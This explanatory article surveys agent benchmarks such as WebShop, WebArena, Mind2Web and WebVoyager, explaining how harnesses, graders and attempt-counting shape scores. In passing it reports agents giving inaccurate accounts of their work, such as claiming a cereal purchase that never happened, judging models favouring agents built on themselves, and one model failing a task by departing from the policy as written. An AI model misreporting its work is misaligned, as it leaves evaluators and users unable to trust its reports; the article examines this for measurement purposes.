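# Benchmarks for multi-step AI agents: what WebShop, HumanEval, SWE-bench and web-task scores measure

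## What goes into an agent's benchmark score

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing again until it stops. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks, such as fixing a bug in a code repository or ordering something from a web shop, plus a procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Laboratories usually publish the success rate, which is the share of tasks on which the agent gets full marks. Developers use this number to compare models, and customers use it to choose products.

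An agent's benchmark score depends on the model and on the many components around it. This is easiest to see in a single run.

### One run in a simulated shop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) includes a complete run from WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent's instruction was to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. It searched the store using almost the same words. The first three results were, in order, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85, a variety pack of fruit snacks, and a six-pack of banana crisps.

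ReAct is a way of prompting in which the model can write a short note before it acts. Here the model wrote a note ruling out the first two products and choosing to look at the banana crisps. Their page offered eleven flavours and three pack sizes. In a second note, it chose apple cinnamon in a pack of six, which was the wrong size. The agent then selected apple cinnamon and the pack of sixteen, and bought it. WebShop's scoring program compares the purchase with the request, and it gave this one 1.0, the maximum. The program does not check the notes, so the wrong pack size in the second note did not lower the score.

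Another agent, with no notes in its prompt, ran the same search, opened the top result and bought the $85 box without choosing a flavour. It scored 0.125.

A step is one action and the observation that comes back, and a trajectory is the full record of steps. The successful trajectory has five actions in the store and two notes. Whoever counts the steps decides whether to include the notes.

### Five things besides the model

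Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, merged results from 30 agent benchmarks into one database and needed a notation that would fit all of them. A task is a pair $T=(I,s_0)$: an instruction $I$ and a starting state $s_0$ of the environment, which is the system the agent acts on. An agent is also a pair, a model $M$ and a harness $H$, the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, manages its memory and decides when to retry or stop. One attempt produces a trajectory $\tau$. One or more graders $v_1,\dots,v_N$ check it, each returning a result $r_i=v_i(\tau)$, and a scoring rule $f$ turns those results into a pass or a fail, $S=f(r_1,\dots,r_N)$. Averaging over the task set $\mathcal{T}$ gives the expected success rate for single attempts:

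$$\text{score}(M,H)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\Pr\big[f(v_1(\tau),\dots,v_N(\tau))=1\big]$$

(Terminology varies. Krsteski and colleagues write "scaffold" for the harness, "verifier" for a grader and "trial" for an attempt.)

An agent's benchmark score depends on the model, the tasks, the environment, the harness, the grader and the rule for counting attempts, though headlines usually mention only the model.

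A benchmark's tasks determine what its score measures, and the score is coarser when there are fewer tasks. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, has 89 tasks, so each one changes the score by 1.1 percentage points. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long programming jobs, has 20, so each task is worth five points.

The environment determines which actions an agent can take and what each action returns. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and wrote scripts that reset them to the same state before a run. Researchers can't do this with live websites, where pages change from week to week and some sites use CAPTCHAs to block bots.

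The harness is the part outsiders see least. The model has no direct access to the website or repository, so the harness prepares the text or images it receives and interprets the text it returns. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the harness's work into six jobs: presenting observations, choosing what stays in the model's context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking results. Each is a design decision, and changing these decisions while keeping the model fixed can move a score by more than ten points.

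Graders range from unit tests to human reviewers, and an agent's score depends as much on what they check as on how strict they are. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked. A grader that reads the transcript might accept this, while one that queries the airline's database will pass the run only if a reservation exists. Checking the final state is safer, but it can also produce misleading results. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, and so failed a flight-booking task as written.

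When a task has several graders, the rule for combining their results can largely determine the score. HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work in the *Messier* collection, has 1,000 tasks and 60,187 separate checks, and an attempt passes only if it satisfies every check for its task. If an agent satisfied each check 95% of the time and each task had 60 checks, it would complete $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%, of the tasks, assuming the checks were independent (which they surely aren't). A reader who saw only the 5% score would probably think the agent was much worse at legal work than it is.

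A score also depends on how attempts are counted, because the same agent may succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. A benchmark therefore has to specify whether it reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds (pass@1), that at least one of k attempts does (pass@k), or that all k do (pass^k).

Some benchmarks package several of these parts together. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder with an instruction, a container (an isolated copy of a computer system), a test suite and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. The benchmark also comes with a standard agent program, Terminus 2, but developers can and do use their own.

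### Answering once and acting many times

In older tests of language models, far fewer things affected the score. HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), is a set of 164 small, hand-written programming problems. The model receives the name of a function and a description of what it should do, such as adding one to every number in a list, and writes the code. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then check the code. The model gets no feedback from the tests, and any second attempt starts again from the same prompt.

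In a multi-step test, the model's input at step $t$ is the history of the run, $c_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action, minus anything the harness has trimmed. The model's own choices produced much of that history. Once the agent in the banana-chip example had opened the page for the $85 box, no purchase from that page could meet the price limit, and the only good move was to go back. Unlike HumanEval, a multi-step test therefore lets a model recover from a mistake, but it also gives the model many more chances to make mistakes.

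Designers of such tests often say the tests measure something like sustained reasoning. Taken literally, this would require an agent to hold a goal over many steps, use what it observed earlier, and notice and repair its mistakes. ReAct's appendix includes runs in which each of these abilities matters. The task in these runs is to put a clean knife on a countertop in ALFWorld, a text game set in a house.

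An agent without notes picked up a knife, walked to a counter, and tried to clean the knife in a sink that was somewhere else. The game responded that nothing happened. The agent did not use this feedback to correct its mistake and repeated the same commands at the same counters until the record ends. A different agent, whose notes could only restate the current goal, began with a plan to find "a clean knife", which left out the cleaning step. It put the dirty knife on the counter and then kept trying to put it there. The full ReAct agent kept a running note of what it had done and what came next, and it finished the task.

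Use of earlier observations is easier to see in shopping tasks. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who looked at several hand-painted pillow covers, decided that the first was the best, and returned to it, taking 17 actions in all. The trained agent in the same study searched, opened one product and bought it.

Researchers chose all of these 2022 runs as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often a current agent gets stuck. They do help us judge what a task demands. The banana chips task took five clicks and searches, with no backtracking, and an agent could do well on a thousand tasks like that without being able to correct a mistake.

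### Steps, human time and tokens

"Long-horizon" is a common label for agent tasks, and it covers at least three different quantities.

The most direct measure is the number of steps a task takes. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the 300 web tasks in its benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, by how many steps a human annotator needed. Tasks with up to five steps are easy, those with six to ten are medium, and those with eleven or more are hard. Step counts are comparable within one benchmark but not across benchmarks, because a search is a single action in WebShop, while in WebArena an agent may have to click on the search box, type the query and press a key.

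Human working time is easier to compare. METR, a research organisation, uses it to estimate the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. But the time depends on the person doing the task. Zhou and colleagues timed five computer science students on WebArena tasks, and they took 110 seconds on average. When Yao and colleagues asked crowdworkers to find WebShop's products on the real Amazon site, they took 815 seconds on average, although the task sounds no harder.

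The number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, measures how much computation an attempt used. Machine time is a similar measure, in seconds. Attempts at SWE-Marathon's tasks average 27.2 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. These figures depend on the agent as much as on the task, since an inefficient harness or a model that keeps repeating the same steps will increase them.

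The three can differ widely. In WebShop, expert humans went through an average of 11.3 pages per purchase and the best-scoring agent 4.5, a ratio of about 2.5. On Amazon, the crowdworkers took 815 seconds and the agents under 8, a ratio of more than 100. The agents also failed more often, partly because they stopped looking so soon. The meaning of "long-horizon" has also changed. Zhou and colleagues applied it to errands that take a student under two minutes, while *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) uses it for programming work that may take a professional hours or days.

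### Seven benchmarks

The table describes seven widely used benchmarks. HumanEval in its original form has no loop, so it is not strictly an agent benchmark, but the later coding benchmarks use its grading method. SWE-bench Verified is a revision of *SWE-bench* (2023), which turned real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub into tasks. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), OpenAI and the original team made the revision because some task descriptions were too vague and some tests too specific.

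| Benchmark | Year | What the agent does | How the benchmark grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2021 | Writes one short Python function from a description | Unit tests |
| WebShop | 2022 | Buys a product that fits a written request in a simulated store | A program compares the product's type, attributes, options and price with the request |
| WebArena | 2023 | Does errands on self-hosted copies of websites | Programs check the answer, the page or the site's database; a model judges freely worded answers |
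| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | Edits a real Python repository to resolve a reported issue | Failing tests must now pass, and existing ones must not break |
| Online-Mind2Web | 2025 | Does errands on 136 live websites | Human reviewers, or a judging model that reads screenshots and actions |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2025 | Makes larger changes, often across several files, in business and developer software | Test scripts |
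| Terminal-Bench | 2025 | Completes technical jobs from a command line | A test suite for each task |

### Three readings of a score

If an agent resolves 60% of the issues in a coding benchmark, that score is a property of the underlying model only if it, or at least the ranking of models, stays roughly the same in another reasonable harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks this often isn't the case, and that comparisons between models of similar strength mean little unless the harness is public.

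A more modest interpretation is that the 60% score measures the model together with its harness. Zhang and colleagues regard this interpretation as the well-defined one, since the test ran the two together. It is still valid only if the tasks can be solved as written, the graders pass the right attempts, and the model did not see the answers in training.

Buyers and policymakers mostly care about whether the score predicts useful work. If it does, an agent that scores 60% should help more with a company's own code than one that scores 40%, and someone could estimate in advance how much more. Even a perfectly fair and repeatable benchmark could fail to predict this if its tasks are tidier than real jobs. Testing this means comparing the scores with how the same agents do on work that wasn't designed as a test.

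## WebShop: buying a described product in a simulated store

WebShop is a good benchmark to examine first because its grader is one short formula and its designers also tried their agents on Amazon and eBay, which allows at least a small comparison between the score and shopping on real sites.

### The store and the grader

Yao and colleagues filled the store with 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon, in five categories: fashion, make-up, electronics, furniture and food. They showed crowdworkers one product at a time and paid them 15 cents to describe it as a request to a shopping assistant. This produced 12,087 instructions, averaging 16 words each. The researchers kept 500 for testing.

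The site has four types of page. The search page has a search bar, the results page lists ten products at a time, the item page shows a product with its price and options (such as size and colour), and the item-detail page gives a longer description. An agent can either search, which is possible only from the search page, or choose a button on the current page. Choosing "Buy" ends the attempt. The search engine ranks products by the words they share with the query, and the same query always returns the same 50 products.

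Each product also has a set of attributes that the agent never sees, such as "waterproof" or "soft sole". The researchers extracted common phrases from the product descriptions, threw out the meaningless ones by hand, and ended up with a pool of 670. Only the grader uses them. When the agent buys something, the grader computes a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r = t\cdot\frac{a+o+b}{A+O+1}$$

Here $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of attributes and options in the request, $a$ and $o$ are how many of them the purchase matches, and $b$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. The factor $t$ is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the titles and categories match. It is there because butter and plant-based meat can both be "cruelty-free" and come in packs of two. (The rule as printed in the paper would give 0.5 to the very product the instruction describes, so it must contain a slip.)

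One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under $90. The grader represents this as two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and the price, so the reward's denominator is 4. An agent that buys the right shoe without selecting the colour gets a reward of $(2+0+1)/4=0.75$.

WebShop reports a task score and a success rate. The task score is the average reward times 100, while the success rate counts only purchases with a reward of exactly 1. An agent that earned 0.75 on every purchase, the reward for the sneakers, would have a task score of 75 and a success rate of zero.

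If $s$ is the success rate and $p$ is the average reward on failed tasks, then

$$\text{task score}=100\,[\,s+(1-s)\,p\,]$$

Anyone with both published numbers can therefore work out $p$, which turns out to be useful for spotting agents that fail in unusual ways.

### What the 2022 agents did

Yao and colleagues tested three kinds of agent. A simple rule-based agent pasted the whole instruction into the search bar and bought the first result without choosing any options. An imitation-learning agent used two small language models trained on 1,012 human shopping sessions, one to write the query and one to pick buttons. The third agent was the imitation learner with its button-picking model trained further by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher reward.

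The table gives their results from the Yao and colleagues conference paper. The last column follows from the first two by the equation above.

| Shopper | Task score | Success rate | Option score | Pages visited | Products opened | Searches | Average reward on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 45.6 | 9.6% | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% | 45.2 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.43 |
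| Imitation + reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 38.9 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 73.9 | 11.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.56 |

The rule scores 45.6 without comparing any products, so a task score in the forties is weak evidence of shopping ability. Its success rate is much lower. Since the rule never selects an option, its few successes must come from instructions that don't require one.

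The two metrics rank the trained agents differently. Reinforcement learning raised the task score by 2.5 points and lowered the success rate by 0.4 points, or two tasks out of 500. The imitation learner's success rate varied by about 2.4 points between training runs, so the drop is probably noise. The safer conclusion is that the extra training increased partial credit but not the number of fully correct orders. It also changed how the agent shopped. In every test episode, the agent made one search and opened one product. It got better at matching attributes, product type and price, and worse at selecting options. This is a plausible result of training on a reward that gives partial credit, such as 0.75 for buying the wrong sneakers.

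The "experts" were the best seven of 13 crowdworkers the researchers had trained for the task. The average across all human participants, including the experts, was 50%. Individual scores ranged from 10% to 69.5%, and the weaker workers often bought the first product they opened, much as the agents did.

### Searching or choosing

An agent can fail because its query doesn't bring up a suitable product, or because it makes bad choices afterwards. To separate these causes, Yao and colleagues built a "choice oracle", a program that can read the hidden attributes and the reward. Given a query, it goes through every result, tries the options and buys whatever gets the highest reward.

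In the conference paper, the oracle succeeded on 57.6% of tasks when it started from the imitation learner's queries. The imitation learner succeeded on 29.1%, so better choices alone would have roughly doubled its success rate. With the experts' last queries, the oracle reached 61.0%, barely more than the experts' own 59.6%, so they seemed to be choosing almost perfectly already.

Yao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2023, and the oracle's success rates changed a lot. It now succeeds on 84.2% of tasks with the model's queries and 87.8% with the experts' last ones, probably because the revised oracle tries every combination of options, while the earlier description mentions only trying the available options. The revision strengthens the conclusion about agents, since the model's queries were good enough for 84% of the tasks but it completed 29%. However, the earlier conclusion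 about people no longer holds, because perfect choices would have raised the experts' success rate by another 28 percentage points.

Search seems to matter less than one might expect. With the instruction pasted in word for word as the query, the oracle earns full marks on 85.4% of tasks, slightly more than with the trained model's queries. But that search misses the original product more than half the time, so in roughly a third of tasks or more, the oracle must have earned full marks with a different product. Many WebShop requests have several acceptable answers that a single search can find, and the hard part is recognising one and selecting the right options.

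The oracle isn't a realistic shopper, of course. It needs hundreds or thousands of steps per purchase, and it has the answer key.

### How much planning a purchase takes

Yao and colleagues present WebShop as a test of long-range decision making, including the memory needed to compare products and go back to an earlier one. Some tasks require this, such as finding a hand-painted pillow cover, which took one person 17 actions. But experts visited an average of 11.3 pages per session while viewing only 1.9 products and making 1.4 searches. In about three-quarters of their sessions, they searched only once. They spent much of a typical session reading about one or two products carefully.

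The researchers also gave the imitation learner a history of one earlier page and its last five actions. Its task score fell slightly, from 59.9 to 57.3. They concluded that agents needed better techniques for using past information. A simpler explanation, that most purchases don't require much memory, fits the result equally well.

More recent results favour the simpler explanation. *BLPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, lists a 7-billion-parameter model that succeeds on 77.6% of WebShop tasks with only a two-step history. An agent with so little memory could hardly do this if most tasks depended on comparing products over a long session.

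The average scores don't show how much of the experts' lead came from exploring. Their largest advantage over the imitation learner, almost 29 points, was in choosing options. Part of that gap may come from reading, such as seeing that a button marked 66"w x 66"h matches a request for shades 66 inches wide and high. Part may also come from leaving a product page that doesn't offer the right size, which requires backtracking.

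### The same agents on Amazon and eBay

Yao and colleagues tested whether the skills carried over to real stores by running the agents on Amazon and eBay with 100 test instructions and no further training. They scored the purchases by hand, using the same formula. Each table cell gives the task score and the success rate.

| Shopper | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 45.6 / 9.6% | 45.8 / 19% | 31.7 / 7% |
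| Imitation learning | 59.9 / 29.1% | 61.5 / 27% | 58.2 / 21% |
| Imitation + reinforcement learning | 62.4 / 28.7% | 65.9 / 25% | 62.3 / 21% |
| Crowdworkers (experts on WebShop) | 82.1 / 59.6% | 88.2 / 65% | 79.7 / 40% |

The trained agents did about as well on Amazon as in the simulation and somewhat worse on eBay, where the search engine sometimes returned no results for long queries. This is encouraging, because they had trained in only one simulated store.

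Their advantage over the rule is less certain. In the simulation, they succeeded three times as often as the rule. On Amazon, which has a better search engine, the rule's success rate doubled and their lead shrank to six or eight tasks out of 100. With a sample that small, a success rate near 25% has a standard error of more than four points, so the Amazon lead could be due to chance. The 14-point lead on eBay is more convincing.

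The agents also had help from a script that converted each real page into WebShop's simplified text and each agent's choice back into a web address. Agents selected options and made purchases inside the researchers' own program, so they didn't have to deal with pop-ups, logins or checkout forms. The test covered unfamiliar products and an unfamiliar search engine, but not the other difficulties of using a live website.

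### Where the grader is too strict

WebShop's grader matches exact phrases. If the request includes "lightweight" and the product description has "easy carry" instead, the purchase loses a mark. Yao and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring purchases by hand and accepting synonyms. The average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9 for 100 expert purchases, but only from 74.9 to 76.3 for 100 purchases by average workers. The automatic score was never higher than the hand score, so it works as a lower bound, but it underrates expert purchases more than those by average workers.

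The researchers planned to fix this, and their follow-up paper, *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, introduced a reward that recognises synonyms and similar wording. This raises the automatic score to 87.7, closing about three-quarters of the gap. For the same paper, they asked 75 people what the simulated shop lacked, and the most useful missing features were customer reviews, similar products and answers to common questions.

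### Language models without shop training

For ReAct, which has the same lead author as WebShop, Yao and colleagues tested a large language model in the store with one worked example in its prompt. When the model could only act, it had a task score of 62.3 and a success rate of 30.1%, about level with the agents trained on a thousand human sessions. Letting it also write notes raised the task score to 66.6 and the success rate to 40.0%.

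The notes raised the task score by about four points and the success rate by about ten. Average reward on failed tasks hardly changed (0.46 without notes, 0.44 with them), so the gain came almost entirely from more purchases that were right in every detail. This is consistent with the researchers' explanation that the model used its notes to identify which of the cryptic options on a page matched the request.

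Published scores for later models are mostly lower, although these models should have done far better. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) reports a task score of 31.8 and a success rate of 23.7% for GPT-4o, and 42.5 and 35.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a success rate of 17.2% for Qwen3.5-397B, a much newer and very large model.

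GPT-4o and Gemini have lower task scores than the rule of buying the first search result, although they complete far more orders correctly. Their average reward on failed tasks is about 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the rule. Since a purchase of roughly the right kind nearly always receives some reward, many of their failed attempts probably ended without a purchase.

The limit on steps may be one reason. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), which follows the 2025 paper's set-up, stops an attempt after 15 turns and shows the agent only the last two steps of its history. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) allows 30 turns. A model that checks several products, or writes its actions in the wrong format a few times, can run out of turns before it buys. Because these figures come from different harnesses, they can't be compared directly, and they don't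 show that language models became worse at shopping after 2022.

### WebShop as a place to train agents

By 2025 researchers were using WebShop heavily as a training environment. Its design suits this use because the store runs locally and behaves the same way every time, and the grader returns rewards for thousands of different instructions without human help.

GiGPO, the method in the 2025 training paper, benefits from the store being repeatable. The model makes eight attempts at the same instruction, and training favours the attempts that earned more than the others. This comparison doesn't identify which clicks in a successful attempt were good, so GiGPO also finds places where several attempts reached an identical page and compares what the agent did next. In the paper's example, one attempt opens the second product on a results page, goes back, opens the first and succeeds. Another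 attempt clicks through to the next page of results and fails. A reward that arrives $n$ steps after an action is discounted by $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so opening the first product gets the most credit, opening the second gets less, and moving to the next page gets none. These comparisons would be much harder on a live site, because the same page rarely appears twice in exactly the same form.

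A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 7.8% of tasks with a plain prompt and 75.2% after this training, with a task score of 86.2. *TAPO* (2026) added another training objective and reached 77.9%.

These success rates are well above the human experts' 59.6%, but the comparison favours the model. The model trained in the same shop that the test uses, with instructions from the same pool and rewards from the same grader, so it could learn which phrases the grader accepts, while the experts lost marks for reasonable synonyms. Nobody has shown that these models would beat careful people under human grading. The results do show that a small model can become very good at WebShop in particular, and that a general model with a prompt does much worse in the same set-up.

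Differences between the training methods are also hard to interpret. GiGPO's 75.2% had a standard deviation of 3.8 points over three runs. *BLPO*'s table lists GiGPO at 77.6%, so two reports of the same method differ by almost as much as *TAPO*'s improvement over it. Some papers, such as *Depth Before Breadth* (November 2026), take their baseline results from earlier publications instead of rerunning the competing methods. That paper still trains the same 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. WebShop has become a standard and legitimate way to compare methods for training small agents, but its scores are little evidence of how well the best current models shop.

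### Harder shops

Newer benchmarks include shopping activities that WebShop leaves out. *AgenticShop* (2026) surveys several of them, including WebMall, in which agents compare offers across four simulated shops, and Amazon-Bench, which includes managing an account and a wish list. *DeepShop* (2025) makes the requests more complicated by adding filters and sorting preferences. Its grader, GPT-4o, agreed with human judges on overall success 86% of the time. GPT-4o with an ordinary Google search completed only 7.3% of DeepShop's tasks. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), the request states only part of what the customer wants, and the agent has to find out the rest from a customer profile and by asking questions.

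*ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to WebShop in design, but it is larger. It uses 2.5 million products from the shopping site Lazada and 3,310 instructions written with the help of GPT-4.1, 900 of them for testing. Agents call six tools, including a product search, a web search and a program that can run code, instead of clicking through pages. The instructions cover four kinds of request: find a product, identify a product from a factual clue, find one shop that sells several items, and stay within a budget while using a voucher.

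GPT-4.1 had the highest success rate of the 17 existing models tested, at 48.2%. It succeeded on 59.6% of the tasks that involved finding a product, but only 30.4% of those with vouchers and budgets. The benchmark also gives partial credit for matching each product's title, price and features, and by that measure GPT-4.1 scored 72.8 on the voucher tasks. As in WebShop, an agent can pick mostly suitable products and still fail most of the orders. Wang and colleagues reviewed 60 of GPT-4.1's failures by hand and found that missing or mismatched product attributes were the most common type.

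Their test of reasoning complicates the ReAct result, because agents did better on simple product searches when they acted without writing out their reasoning first. Reasoning helped on the voucher and budget tasks, where an agent has to work out which combination of products qualifies.

Wang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on GPT-4.1's successful attempts and then with reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 18.0% to 48.7%, half a point above GPT-4.1's. It did better than GPT-4.1 at finding one shop for several items (53.2% against 46.4%) but much worse on requests that depended on outside knowledge (46.7% against 62.0%).

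## Errands on replica and live websites

WebShop has one store and one kind of errand. Researchers can test agents on a wider range of websites in three ways. They can record real pages and check whether the agent chooses the same clicks as a person did, but a recorded page can't respond to an unexpected click. They can build working copies of websites and inspect them once the agent has finished, but the copies cover only a few sites and are tidier than the originals. Or they can send the agent to live sites and review what it did there, which is the most realistic test but can't be repeated exactly.

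### Recorded pages

For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded pages from 137 popular websites while crowdworkers carried out 2,350 tasks on them. An example of the kind of request they had in mind is "What is the weather for New York tomorrow?" To answer it, a person might type New York into the location field, click the search button and choose the tab for tomorrow.

The benchmark treats each of these actions as a separate question. The agent receives the request, the recorded page and the correct actions so far, and must name the next element and what to do with it. A step is correct if both match the record, and a task succeeds only if all its steps are correct.

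This test is easy to run and repeat because no website has to be running, but it fails agents that take a different route. If an agent looked for the forecast in a menu, it would fail at its first click, even if the menu led to the right page on the real site. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and accept some equivalent elements on the same page, but they miss others. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that its agent lost marks for choosing an element that was nested inside the expected one and did the same thing, and for clicking a text box before typing in it.

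The step score can also overstate an agent's ability. The agent always receives the correct history, so it can get credit for the third step of a task even if it would have failed at the first. In the original study, the model with the best step score got 52.0% of steps right on websites it had seen in training, but completed only 5.2% of the tasks.

### Replica sites

WebArena uses working websites, so an agent can take any route through them. Zhou and colleagues wrote 812 tasks from 241 templates. One task is to ask on a copy of a forum whether a car is necessary in New York. The agent finds the right board, writes a post and submits it. A program then looks up the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC".

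This check is much better than comparing clicks, but it would grade some posts wrongly. For example, it would fail "Do I need a car in New York City?" and pass "I crashed a car in NYC".

Other tasks use different checks. When the agent has to name the customer with the most cancellations, its answer must be exactly "Samantha Jones". When it has to give a customer's name and email address, the answer only has to contain both. When it has to compare walking and driving times, GPT-4 judges whether the answer means the same as the reference, since there are many ways to write "2h58min". If the task is to open a list of merge requests (proposed code changes), the program compares the page's URL with the expected one. An agent that reaches the same list at a different URL can therefore fail. The program also doesn't check what the agent tells the user, so an agent can pass by opening the right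 page even if it then says something false about it.

Checking the site's database avoids most problems with wording. It can still fail an agent that found a different but equally good solution, as in the flight-booking example, and it may pass one that placed the right order but also bought items the user didn't ask for.

Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the correct answer is "N/A". The published success rates imply that there are about 36 of these tasks, so an agent that answered "N/A" every time would score about 4%, which mattered in 2023, when scores were low. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it labelled 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and scored 11.70%. Without that instruction it scored 14.41%, although it recognised fewer of the impossible tasks.

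The students who tried a sample of the tasks succeeded on 78.24% of them. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time, or from leaving part of it undone.

### How often the graders are wrong

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, measured the errors of automatic graders. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, including WebArena, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own rules and of several judging models. (A judging model is a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether it succeeded.)

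Of the runs that the rules passed, 83.8% had really succeeded (the rules' precision), but the rules passed only 55.9% of all successful runs (their recall). In one run, the rules wrongly failed an agent that was asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the rule accepted only the park's name.

The number of correct passes equals precision times all passes, and it also equals recall times all true successes. Therefore

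$$\frac{\text{measured success rate}}{\text{true success rate}}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

This ratio is 0.67 for the rules, so they understated success by about a third. GPT-4o, the judging model with the highest precision, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. Its ratio is 1.19, so it overstated success by about a fifth.

These errors affected some agents more than others, which changed their ranking. On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o a higher success rate than Qwen2.5-VL (42.3% to 33.3%), while the rules gave it a lower one (25.6% to 29.5%).

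Judging models accept an agent's account of its own work too readily. One agent was asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the right cereal in the cart, reported finding it, and stopped without buying it. The judging model ruled that the agent had bought the cereal. In another run, the agent opened the second item in the first row of a page but described it as the second item in the second row. The judging model, which had no screenshot, accepted this description.

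Two experts who labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs agreed on success only 89.3% of the time, so a judging model that agreed with an expert 90% of the time would be about as consistent as a second expert.

WebArena's scoring rules still reject some successful runs by more capable agents. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT 5.5 on 165 of WebArena's tasks and had people review every failure. In the best of four set-ups, the rules passed 51 runs (30.91%), and the reviewers found 12 more that had done what the task asked, which raised the score to 38.18%.

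The reviewers didn't check the passes, so the corrected score could only go up. In the earlier study, about 21% of the passes the rules gave on WebArena were wrong. At that rate, about 11 of the 51 passes here would be false, and the false passes and false failures would nearly cancel. The 165 tasks are a cleaner set, so the real number of false passes is probably lower, but 38% shouldn't be treated as the true score.

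The audit also shows that grading errors can produce a false result. In a set-up without written guidance for each task, raising the limit from 15 steps to 25 appeared to make GPT 5.5 worse, with 43 passes instead of 49. After the corrections, the totals were 57 and 58.

### Live sites

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 643 tasks across 15 live websites. In one task, the agent must use Apple's site to find the pickup location nearest zip code 90038 for a Smart Folio, an iPad cover. The agent searches for the product, opens its page, enters the zip code and answers "Apple Tower Theatre".

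The right answer could change as soon as that shop runs out of covers, so a fixed answer key is of little use. The researchers found that only 22.3% of the tasks had answers that were stable even in the short term, so they relied mainly on people to review every screenshot and action and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Reviewers can still miss an error that looks plausible. An agent asked for the cheapest product may name a cheap one already on the screen, and the reviewer has to notice that it never sorted the list by price.

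He and colleagues also tried GPT-4V as a judge. On 300 tasks, its verdicts matched human judgements 75.3% of the time when it was given only the last screenshot and 85.3% when it was given all of them. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each gave the highest score to the agent built on the same model, which suggests bias. Claude 3 Opus gave the Claude-based agent 61.6%, while the other two judges ranked that agent last.

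### *An Illusion of Progress?*

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues tested whether those scores reflected a general ability to do ordinary errands on the web by running six agents on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements.

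*WEBSIGHT* (Bhathal and Gupta, 2025) lists published WebVoyager scores for two of the same agents, Browser Use and Agent-E. Xue and colleagues describe the score of OpenAI's Operator as close to 90%.

| Agent | Published WebVoyager score | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | – | 30.7% |
| Agent-E | 73.1% | 28.0% |
| Browser Use | 89.1% | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | – | 29.0% |
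| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | – | 56.3% |
| Operator | close to 90% | 61.3% |

Three of the five newer agents scored slightly below SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The differences are too small to mean much, since a score near 30% on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points. It is surprising, though, that agents with WebVoyager scores of 73% and 89% weren't far ahead of SeeAct. Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Operator roughly doubled SeeAct's score, so some of the progress was real.

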